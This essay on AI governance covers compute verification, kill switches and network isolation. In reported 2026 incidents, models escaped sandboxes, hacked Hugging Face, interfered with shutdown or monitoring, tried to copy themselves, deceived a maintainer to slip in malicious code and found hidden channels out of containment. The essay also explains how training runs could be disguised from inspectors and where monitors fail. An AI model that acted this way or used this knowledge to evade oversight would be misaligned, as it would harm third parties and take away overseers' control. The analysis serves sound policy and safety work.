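Chips that train one large model exchange data constantly, while chips that run a finished model for customers mostly work in small groups. An inspector could therefore often recognise a big training run by metering the power supply and network cables, without reading anyone's data. The UN board says such meters could be added to existing hardware, with protection against tampering, but can't reveal what is inside the computation.

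Developers can also make training harder to recognise. Decentralised projects such as Covenant-72B exchange much less data than conventional training, and reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

A more exact method is to run part of the work again, which can provide a proof of training:

1. The developer records its code, its data and the state of the model at regular intervals.
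2. It gives the verifier a digital fingerprint of each record, so that it can't alter the records later.
3. The verifier picks some intervals at random and repeats the computation.
4. If the results don't match, apart from small rounding differences, the developer has to explain why.

Checking records at random lets the verifier repeat only a small part of the computation. If a developer has falsified a fraction *f* of its records and the verifier repeats the computation behind *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1% of the records false, 300 checks give a 95% chance. If the records cover 100,000 equal intervals, those checks repeat only 0.3% of the computation.

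The developer could keep perfect records for one job while the chips did something else. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore proposes tapping the network cables to collect evidence independently of the developer. The verifier would rerun samples of the work on machines with no outside connection, to keep the developer's secrets from leaking.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
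|---|---|---|
| Power and network meters | How hard the chips are working and how much they communicate | Add-ons to existing hardware, which need protection against tampering |
| Rerunning samples | Whether the declared work produced the recorded results | Pilot stage |
| Confidential computing, in which a chip keeps its data encrypted | That a chip ran agreed code on private data | Available in the newest chips, but probably not secure against governments |
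| Checks built into future chips | In principle, almost anything about the computation | Experts' estimates range from two years to never |

The engineering company Amodo is building a pilot of the rerunning method on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such tools and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies describe their work in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. They have an interest in being optimistic, but having people try to break the system is the right way to test it. One rack is still far smaller than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, and none of these methods can check a chip in a building that the inspectors don't know about.

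### Plan A's 98.5%

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed scheme for combining these tools. In its scenario, the United States and China agree to control the pace of AI together, though neither trusts the other. Scott Alexander, who wrote part of it, explains the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A*.

Both governments would order chip factories to supply only licensed customers and send auditors to check. They would then find the chips already in use and move them to registered data centres, where each side's inspectors could install monitoring equipment and make sure nobody tampered with it. Alexander says this equipment would take one or two years to develop. Eventually, either government would also be able to stop the chips from running.

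The project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records from companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC would lead to most of the others. Nobody has tried this, so the figure comes from modelling how much a determined government could hide. The project assumed that China began diverting chips a year before the deal and that American officials enforced the rules competently. Its 80% range for the hidden share was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, so its estimate of 1.5% untraced is somewhat cautious.

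Past smuggling is consistent with this estimate. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by early 2029, and Epoch AI's median figure for smuggling through 2025 would be 0.3% of that. But this smuggling went on for years while the United States was trying to stop it, so "competent enforcement" is a demanding assumption.

A hidden 1.5% would also amount to 3 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and enough for a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days. If the chips were all H100s, they would draw about 2 gigawatts, though newer chips would need less. Someone might notice that much electricity going to a site with no declared purpose.

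Alexander reports that the project calculated a secret programme of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have so much less compute than everyone else. This estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If their efficiency tripled every year, in less than four years the hidden chips could do what all the world's chips could do at the start. Plan A therefore also tries to slow algorithmic progress. Alexander accepts that the arrangement would stop working once somebody could train a dangerous model on an ordinary university's hardware, since anyone might then be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

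### The surveillance dispute

David Schneider-Joseph, who advised the US government on its AI chip export controls, thinks that strict control of compute would require a great deal of surveillance. He rejects the comparison that supporters often make between AI chips and uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can watch the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and the same chip can switch from harmless to dangerous work within hours.

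An inspector would therefore need to know what the chips were doing. Schneider-Joseph spent months looking for a technical method that would identify only the dangerous work and keep the rest private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Whoever ran such a system would have great power over a resource that everybody needed, and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. He considers some export restrictions and customer checks justifiable, but thinks that the risks grow as the rules get stricter.

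Alexander replies in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that governments already regulate many industries this way. American factories that make controlled medicines such as Xanax, and the pharmacies that sell them, must register and accept inspections. The paperwork annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14 and the country hasn't become a police state. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and bigger companies own them. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make the chip industry more heavily regulated than about 95% of industries.

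Alexander adds that people already tolerate more intrusive monitoring. Banks, for example, check whom their customers pay. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that about a dozen employees had debated whether to report the killer's conversations with ChatGPT to the police. Alexander also says that the Trump administration quietly adopted several comparable chip controls in January. This example is weaker than he suggests, because the January rule sets conditions for selling certain chips to China and does not apply to domestic buyers.

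The pharmacy comparison works well for factories, sales and storage, but less well for what happens on the chips. Alexander describes how pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled medicine in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The equivalent here would be a record of what each person used AI for.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, focuses on this point. Plan A would place optical taps on data-centre cables that let governments read what users send to AI models and what the models answer. If most of the economy ran on AI, governments could read almost everything. The plan promises consumers "zero data retention", meaning companies would delete conversations immediately. But according to the critique, it reserves this protection for 100,000 H100-equivalents and allows up to 100 billion, a million times as many, without it. The critique also finds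 nothing in the plan that would stop a government from dropping the promise.

One of Plan A's writers replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. The writer also argued that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about it. This is a fair reason to prefer Plan A to an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the privacy protections are easy to remove.

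Rerunning samples in a sealed room might eventually weaken Schneider-Joseph's argument, at least for narrow questions such as whether a set of chips is training a model. The equipment could be limited to reporting a yes or no. But users would have to trust that it reported nothing else, and the governments they were worried about would control it.

### A gamer, a university and a cloud customer

Almost nothing would change for someone with a gaming computer. Plan A would regulate specialised chips such as the H100, which Alexander prices at $40,000, but not existing laptops and phones. If world production of consumer hardware seemed likely to roughly double, governments might tax it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they couldn't train AI. Location checks could affect a few gamers sooner. NVIDIA's fastest gaming cards are powerful enough that American export controls restrict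 their sale to China, so a location-check law that used the same definition would cover some of them abroad.

**The university cluster.** A research group with 64 H100s owns about $2.6 million worth of chips. The Chip Security Act would not affect a group in the United States, but a university abroad that imported new chips might have to accept location checks or audits. Under Plan A, the group would have to put its chips in a registered, highly secure data centre and use them remotely, publish the size of its training runs and be able to prove what code it ran. Many universities would probably find this too burdensome and rent chips instead of owning them. Governments could exempt clusters of this size, but 450 of them contain enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, if slow connections between sites didn't hold it back. The exemption would therefore be safe only if the authority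 knew who owned each cluster.

Suppose a small law firm rents eight chips from a cloud company to search its clients' documents. Proving its identity would be no more intrusive than opening a bank account. Letting an inspector rerun random samples of its work would be much more intrusive, because the samples would contain confidential documents, and Schneider-Joseph's objection is strong here. But the inspector has little reason to check the work, because eight chips are far too few for a frontier training run and the cloud company's bills already show how many the firm uses. An authority could check every customer's identity and the size of every job, and examine the computation itself only when a customer, or several customers with the same owner, rented thousands of chips.

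## Kill switches: who can stop a model, and when it is too late

An inspector who finds an illegal training run, or an engineer who sees a model breaking into someone's server, needs a way to stop it. People usually call this a kill switch, but the term covers four different controls.

| Control | Who holds it | What it stops | How fast | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a running model | The developer, or whoever else hosts the model | One job, or all use of the model on the host's machines | Seconds to minutes | Copies elsewhere, and any programs the model has started on other computers |
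| Stopping a training run | The developer, or the cloud company that rents out the chips | Further changes to the weights | Seconds to minutes | Earlier saved versions of the model |
| Cutting power to a data centre | The site's operator | Every job in the building, including other customers' | Seconds, once the backup power is off too | The same model at other sites |
| Disabling chips remotely | The chipmaker or a government, depending on the design | Everything the chips were doing | Seconds by command, or weeks if a permit has to expire | Chips without the lock |

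A stopped training run is easy to resume, because developers save the weights at regular intervals and usually lose a few hours of progress at most. During pre-training the model only predicts text, so stopping the run only keeps it from becoming more capable. In reinforcement learning the model practises tasks, often with tools, so it can do damage before training ends.

It is hard to stop a model by cutting the power. Data centres have batteries and generators for grid failures, so their chips would keep running if a utility disconnected them. Many cloud services also move work to another site when one goes down, and the model would then continue running there.

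Designers could build a remote lock into chips in two ways. A chip could obey a signed stop command, which would work in seconds but only if the chip was online. Or it could need a new permit every few weeks and stop when the last one expired, which would work even if someone had disconnected the chip. Plan A would eventually give the American and Chinese governments some control of this kind, but no government is publicly known to have it now.

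### Two attempts to require a switch

California nearly made a kill switch compulsory in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a prompt "full shutdown" of the training, the model and any modified versions under the developer's control. Wiener had narrowed the duty to those versions after open-weight developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Cloud companies would also have needed a way to cut off customers who rented enough chips to train such a model.

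Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whatever people used them for, and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not include a shutdown requirement.

In July 2026, days after news broke of the Hugging Face hack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing and that earn at least $500 million a year from it. They would have to be able to stop the model's output, cut off all its users or one suspicious account, and shut it down completely. Unlike SB 1047, the bill doesn't mention stopping a training run.

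The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. It would have 90 days to issue binding requirements but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, so companies would have to comply before they had the agency's guidance on good practice.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down a model after any of these incidents:

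- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by altering its own safety restrictions.

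The government can issue an order only after an incident has happened. But only one of the four types of incident involves serious harm, so the government could act on a warning sign.

A company without the required controls could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would equal the smallest covered company's yearly revenue from the model. But the bill excuses a technical defect that the company fixes within 30 days of discovering it, so a company whose switch failed in an emergency might pay nothing.

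A company could ask the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. This procedure is much clearer than the one Anthropic had when it withdrew Fable 5, although no judge would have to see the evidence first and the order would have no expiry date.

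According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face hack and the Fable 5 suspension. The bill's text only weakly supports this. All four kinds of incident in the bill exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the hack began in an internal evaluation, as OpenAI acknowledged in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Government lawyers could argue that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment, but Congress would do better to write that into the bill. In the Fable 5 case, researchers got past the model's safeguards and it did what they asked, which would be hard to call a loss of control.

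In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If Congress doesn't, the bill will lapse in January with the others.

### How OpenAI's switch failed, and what replaced it

When one of its models escaped in September, OpenAI already had a stopping rule, which it had adopted in August after the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Under the rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

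On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

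Reuters reported that OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and had resumed training by late October. During the pause, the company also stopped running those models with tools and decided not to resume training the one that had escaped. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that during the pause the company delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. No regulator ordered the pause or decided when it was safe to end it. OpenAI had said only that it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

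OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system, also called Control Room, for stopping research jobs. The system tracks every job in which a model produces output on OpenAI's research machines, including the practice tasks used in training. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the output of every tracked job if Control Room itself goes down. According to the Japanese report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a job also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

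The thirty-five seconds begin only when a person or program decides to stop the job. Noticing the problem and deciding to act can take an hour, even when everyone follows the August procedures. A faster switch would have made no difference in the Medicare breach, because OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice it.

In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading company, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes and lost the company more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody had acted on them.

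Good monitoring also takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much as the activity being monitored. Monitoring of customers' use is less complete than monitoring of research. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the company can automatically stop a misbehaving model on its API only when the customer uses certain features that let the monitor recognise a continuing conversation. For some other requests, it can alert the customer but can't stop the conversation. This monitoring doesn't cover one of the company's main interfaces, though other safety checks do.

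### Copies beyond the developer's reach

The weights of an open model are an ordinary file. Anyone who downloads it can run the model with free software on a computer with no connection to the developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, runs on a single H100 GPU. If OpenAI and every hosting site deleted their copies, the ones already downloaded would still work, and anyone who had one could upload it again.

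A developer could add an expiry date to a model, but users control the software that runs the weights and could remove the check. Authorities could search computers for files identical to the original, but even slight retraining changes the weights, so a retrained copy would not match.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA, its first major language model, to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model remained easy to find.

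After a dangerous open-weight model is published, an authority could still tell cloud companies not to host it, which would keep most businesses from using it. If the chips had remote locks, the authority could also disable a large cluster running the model, but it would need to know which cluster, and the owner's other work there would stop too. Neither measure would do much about thousands of people with a copy at home or in the office, so the last good opportunity to stop an open-weight model is before the developer publishes it.

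The developer also cannot shut down a stolen copy of a model, though at first there may be only one. If the developer notices the theft within hours, the police and cloud companies might find the copy before it spreads. Shutting down the developer's own service would not affect the thief, and could make matters worse by depriving defenders of a model as capable as the one used to attack them.

A model could even copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its developer had switched off every machine it owned. Some models have interfered with shutdown or monitoring, mostly in controlled tests. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says, in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that some have also tried to copy themselves this way.

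### When stopping does harm

Suppose hospitals use a model to read scans and check prescriptions, and the model starts behaving dangerously somewhere else. Shutting it down everywhere would stop the danger but could also kill patients. The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 gives some idea of what a sudden shutdown might do. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries had to postpone operations.

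The AI Kill Switch Act asks CISA to consider this risk and measures short of a shutdown. A company could slow the model down, disable one of its abilities, or move hospitals to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Moving to an earlier version is probably easiest, but that version may have the same fault. Hospitals should therefore also practise working without the model, as they already practise for failures of power and electronic records. Otherwise an official might hesitate to shut down the models that people depend on most.

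False alarms matter much less during training than after release. At the rental prices used earlier, renting the chips for a run the size of Grok 4's would cost roughly $220,000 to $435,000 an hour. If false alarms stopped the run for an hour on each of its 100 days, they would add only about 4% to the bill, so a developer can stop training first and investigate afterwards. With a public model, a false alarm cuts off every customer, so the case for shutting off a single account or ability first is much stronger.

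An attacker who seized the switch could use it for blackmail, or to shut down an enemy's hospitals and factories during a war. The risk is greatest with chip locks, because one stolen key might disable chips worldwide. NVIDIA argues that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers, and its commercial interest doesn't make that argument wrong. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several parties to approve a command, giving different groups of chips different keys, and ensuring that the lock could only stop a chip, not read or alter what was on it.

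Making a switch safe against one kind of failure can expose it to another. Research output stops if Control Room goes down, so a model can't escape control by disabling the system, but an attacker who disabled it could halt OpenAI's research. That is a sensible choice for research, which can wait, but it would be a bad one for a model that hospitals were using without a backup.

### Is a switch cheap insurance?

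Supporters of the bill think a switch would burden developers little and might even help them. Mark Beall, who runs an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, compared the switch in the bill's announcement to the brakes that let people drive a car fast. He expects companies that can shut down their agents to release them sooner and win over cautious customers. In a poll by another advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, 86% of American voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

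The switch itself seems cheap. Any company that sells access to a model can already turn it off, and Anthropic withdrew two models with about 90 minutes' notice. Making that ability faster and more reliable should cost little compared with a $100 million training run. A kill switch is less of a bargain as insurance if the cost includes the monitoring needed to know when to use it.

The main objection is that a kill switch works only on a system that is still under control. It can't stop a downloaded or stolen copy, and it may come too late for a model that hides what it is doing. A government that relied on a kill switch might let developers train or release models that it would otherwise block. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security applies here, although he was writing about SB 1047 as a whole.

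This is a strong reason not to treat a switch as the main protection against the worst outcomes, but it does little to justify going without one. In both the Medicare breach and the September escape, OpenAI was running the model itself and could have stopped it sooner. A switch is most useful early, while a misbehaving model is still on machines its developer controls. Protecting the weights prolongs that period.

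Drills could show whether a company would use the time. An inspector could pick a running job without warning, tell the company to stop it, and measure how long every copy took to stop. Other drills could send a realistic alert to the night shift, or disable the stopping system to see whether the jobs stopped as well. Hospitals and other important users could take part to check that their backups worked.

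A few successful drills are weak evidence that a kill switch is reliable. If a switch fails one time in ten, 30 drills have a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it fails one time in a hundred, inspectors need about 300 drills for a 95% chance. Running 300 drills is practical for a software stop that takes 35 seconds, but hardly practical for cutting the power to a data centre.

Ordinary drills also use jobs that don't resist. A harder test would put a capable model in a strongly isolated copy of the system and let it try to keep running. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI used its strongest models in a similar way to attack its own containment. The result of the harder test would still be uncertain, since the model might recognise that it was being tested.

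The AI Kill Switch Act would have CISA verify that a company had obeyed a shutdown order. It doesn't mention drills beforehand, but CISA could add them to its rules. OpenAI has argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, ideally in a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration and accepts that AI may be harder to assess so rigorously. But a developer could already include in its safety documentation the date of its last shutdown drill, how long the drill took and what failed.

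## Limits on internet access during training and testing

Network isolation limits in advance what a model can reach, so that a mistake stays on the developer's own machines, whereas a stop command comes after the model has started doing something wrong. Isolation can be partial or complete.

| Degree | What the model can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Only material that staff copy in, such as a stored part of the web | The copy goes out of date and doesn't respond like a real website |
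| One-way or filtered connection | Incoming data, or pages that a gateway lets it read | A filter can miss a disguised message |
| Approved list | Named sites only | Many useful sites accept posts and uploads |
| Open access with monitoring | The whole internet | Staff may notice trouble too late |

A truly one-way connection uses hardware that can pass data in only one direction. Some nuclear plants use one to send readings out of a control system without letting commands in. An ordinary web browser can't work over such a connection because it has to send a request to get a page. A filtered connection lets requests through and tries to block other outgoing data, such as completed forms, but even a request carries a little information out.

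These limits apply to a model under development. A released agent may also have limits, such as being allowed to read a customer's email but not send any. Cutting off a user or a country restricts people's access to the model, not the model's access to the internet. The export order on Fable 5 was a restriction of this kind.

### Two incidents in July 2026

The models that hacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company was testing their hacking ability in a "sandbox" separated from its other systems and the public internet. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models got out, attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face and four other services that Fortune did not name. One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model did most of the hacking.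 OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In May, agents under test began communicating with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they compromised an internal service and caused an outage. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw models leaving the sandbox in late May but let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, that the company failed to act on several signs.

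The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a different kind of accident later that month, after deliberately allowing internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents needed to download tools, and that the institute wanted to test what a model could do under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

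AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

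The activity went on from 25 to 28 July before general security monitoring detected it. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It admits that some tasks were set up wrongly, so the agent believed it could not succeed within the rules, but some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. AISI can't say for certain when the agents understood that their targets were real.

An isolation rule would have affected these two cases differently. AISI's agents had no network barrier to break, so a rule against live internet access would have prevented everything they did, provided the required barrier held. A list of approved sites might not have, because the worst attempt took place on a software site that almost any such list for programming agents would include. Until the models got out, OpenAI would have seemed to comply with a rule that only required isolation. A useful rule therefore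 has to cover how well the barrier works and what staff do when they see it failing.

### OpenAI's offline rule

OpenAI tried partial measures first. Right after the hack, it paused its frontier models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet, then reviewed the runs one by one. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that by August the company was rebuilding its network so that a single compromised component wouldn't be enough to let a model out. A model reached the internet again in September, through the configuration error described earlier. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the first round of upgrades had not been enough.

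In October, OpenAI cut live internet access from all its frontier training, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). Its models now use a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). Earlier that month, Anthropic made a narrower change, ending live web access for internal evaluations after its Claude models submitted real forms and worked around sites' restrictions, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

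OpenAI had previously recommended offline operation for a different reason, to protect model weights from theft. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* reported the company's proposal that AI systems should be able to run without a connection to untrusted networks. The same isolation can also keep a model contained. Containing a capable model is harder in one respect than keeping thieves out, because the model is already inside and may spend days looking for a gap.

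When OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the new barriers, they found ways out of hardened environments, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. The tests are meant to find such gaps before a model in training does, but the results make it hard to treat "offline" as a guarantee. In November, the company said the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It now also monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

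### What developers lose

Keeping a model offline hinders pre-training little, but it hinders training much more once the model practises tasks. Suppose an agent is learning to book train tickets. A stored copy of a booking website can show the timetable, but it can't process a purchase or show that a train has been cancelled halfway through the booking. The developer can build a simulated booking site, but that takes work, and simulations leave out many of the oddities that make real websites difficult.

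Training a model only on fake websites could also lead it to treat real ones as practice. This worry is more than theoretical, because AISI was uncertain what its agents believed.

Research agents need recent papers and code. A company can store most of both inside the barrier, but the copy will miss the newest work, and the company must also secure every service that supplies the material. OpenAI has adopted offline development for its most advanced models, although people at AI companies had recently called it almost unworkable, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026). That judgement was too pessimistic, at least for a company with OpenAI's money. OpenAI said in August that its new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it published no figures. A significant number of projects were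 still waiting to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety research first, which suggests that isolation had delayed that work too.

When outside evaluators test a model without internet access, they may also understate what a criminal could do with it online. AISI's answer is to allow internet access but require a reason each time, with finer controls on where the agent can go and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Evaluators also need a way to reach an isolated model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. This gives them access without opening the network, but OpenAI still controls who comes in.

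### Containment levels in biology

Biologists have long used stricter containment for more dangerous work. American laboratories use four biosafety levels. AI has no equivalent standard, but the last column below sketches what one might look like.

| Level | Typical organism | Containment | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | An open bench and hand-washing | Ordinary internet access |
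| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted entry, with cabinets for work that could spray droplets | An approved list of sites, with records |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Two sets of doors and air that flows inwards | Reading through a filter, with live monitoring |
| 4 | Ebola virus | A separate zone and full-body suits with their own air supply | No live connection, and regular attacks on the barrier |

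The level depends on the work as well as the organism, because growing a large quantity of a microbe is riskier than examining a small sample. The same principle applies well to AI. AISI's test combined a very capable model, a hacking task, disabled filters and an open connection, so it would have required a higher level than using the same model to summarise documents.

OpenAI already has a simpler version. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capabilities needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that GPT-6 Astra was the first model it had rated Critical for hacking or any other capability. OpenAI had therefore not rated any model Critical when its models hacked Hugging Face in July.

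The main weakness of the comparison with biosafety levels is that a biologist usually knows which microbe is in the tube before opening it, whereas a developer finds out what a model can do by training and testing it. The rule would have to assign a level in advance, based on the model's predecessor and the size of the training run, and lower it only after tests. Some harmless models would therefore be kept behind expensive barriers for a while. Unlike a microbe, a model might also look for ways around those barriers.

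Biological containment can fail even at high-security sites. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from one at Pirbright in England, probably through leaking drains, and infected nearby farms. A government institute and a vaccine company shared the site, and the ministry that licensed the work was also a major customer of the institute. Shared equipment and an inspector with a stake in the business would be just as dangerous in AI.

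### Could isolation be a legal duty?

California, New York and the EU do not require frontier developers to train or test models offline. The EU's AI Act has a much more general requirement that providers of models with systemic risk have adequate cybersecurity. Constantin notes that the Act may not cover the research model OpenAI blames for the July incident. The published comparisons of the main federal bills mention no offline requirement either, though regulators could write one into the standards the SAFE draft would require. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 concerns monitoring.

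OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that some of the company's internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, and the offline rule appears to be one of them. OpenAI could therefore legally drop it at any time. It could make the rule binding under SB 53 by adding it to its published framework, but the risk of a fine for breaking it is a reason not to.

A law would work best if it covered runs in which a capable model can execute code or use tools, the criterion OpenAI used for its first pause. It would then not affect most ordinary machine learning, such as a student training a small language model or a hospital training a program to read scans, because those models would not be connected to the internet in the first place.

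The inspectors could come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation or, under SAFE, from the evaluators inside each company. A single visit to check the cabling would prove little, because one configuration change the next day can undo the isolation. Inspectors would need continuous records from the gateway and permission to attack it themselves. For developers that rent their chips, the cloud company could supply a second set of records. The same rules should apply to government testers, given what happened at AISI.

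Isolation is harder to enforce at small laboratories. Disconnecting eight chips costs almost nothing, but no inspector would know if someone plugged them back in. In biology, the law can control small laboratories through their supplies. An American laboratory, for example, must register with the federal government before anyone may lawfully send it Ebola virus. But anyone can download an open-weight model and train it on hacking tasks with a live internet connection. A cloud company could require isolation for such work on rented machines, but it would need to know what the customer was doing, which raises the same privacy problem as checking computations.

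### After training

Isolation does little once a company sells the model as an online service. Customers connect it to their email, their code and the web, because an agent without that access is of little use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns containment to the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment to public release.

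A released model may be better supervised than one under test. OpenAI's technical report says the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognised the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Models in development may also not have finished safety training, so there is a good case for limiting them more strictly than released models.

Limits on internet access are difficult to apply to internal use. A rule limited to training and testing might not have applied to the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. Without a live connection, the agent could not have reached the portal, and a stored copy of published statistics might have been enough for its task. But extending the rule to all internal use would remove web access from every agent that a company's staff rely on, including those that fix the company's security.

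As a compromise, a developer could connect a model to the internet gradually. The model could start with stored pages, then read live ones through a filter, then use approved sites whose owners had agreed to take part, with a review before each step. This would give the developer some evidence of how the model behaves online before customers use it. If the weights are open, the last step can't be gradual, because whoever downloads the model decides what to connect it to.

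## What the law allows: restricting private research in nuclear physics, genetics, cryptography and AI

Licences, compute caps and isolation rules mostly restrict what developers do with chips and models. A government can also restrict research directly, by deciding who may do it or who may read the results. The United States has tried this in nuclear physics, genetics and cryptography, but has never completely banned private work in those fields.

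### Nuclear physics: monopoly, then licences

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government told them to. In 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in the United States, and several colleagues held back papers that might have helped Germany build a bomb. One of these papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists concluded from faulty measurements that it would not, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

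After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the field a government monopoly. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a bomb) and nearly every plant that could produce it. Outside researchers could still work under contract to the Commission or with material it supplied.

The Act also created a category called "restricted data", which covered information about atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone with no connection to the government, unless the Commission released it. Lawyers call this "born secret".

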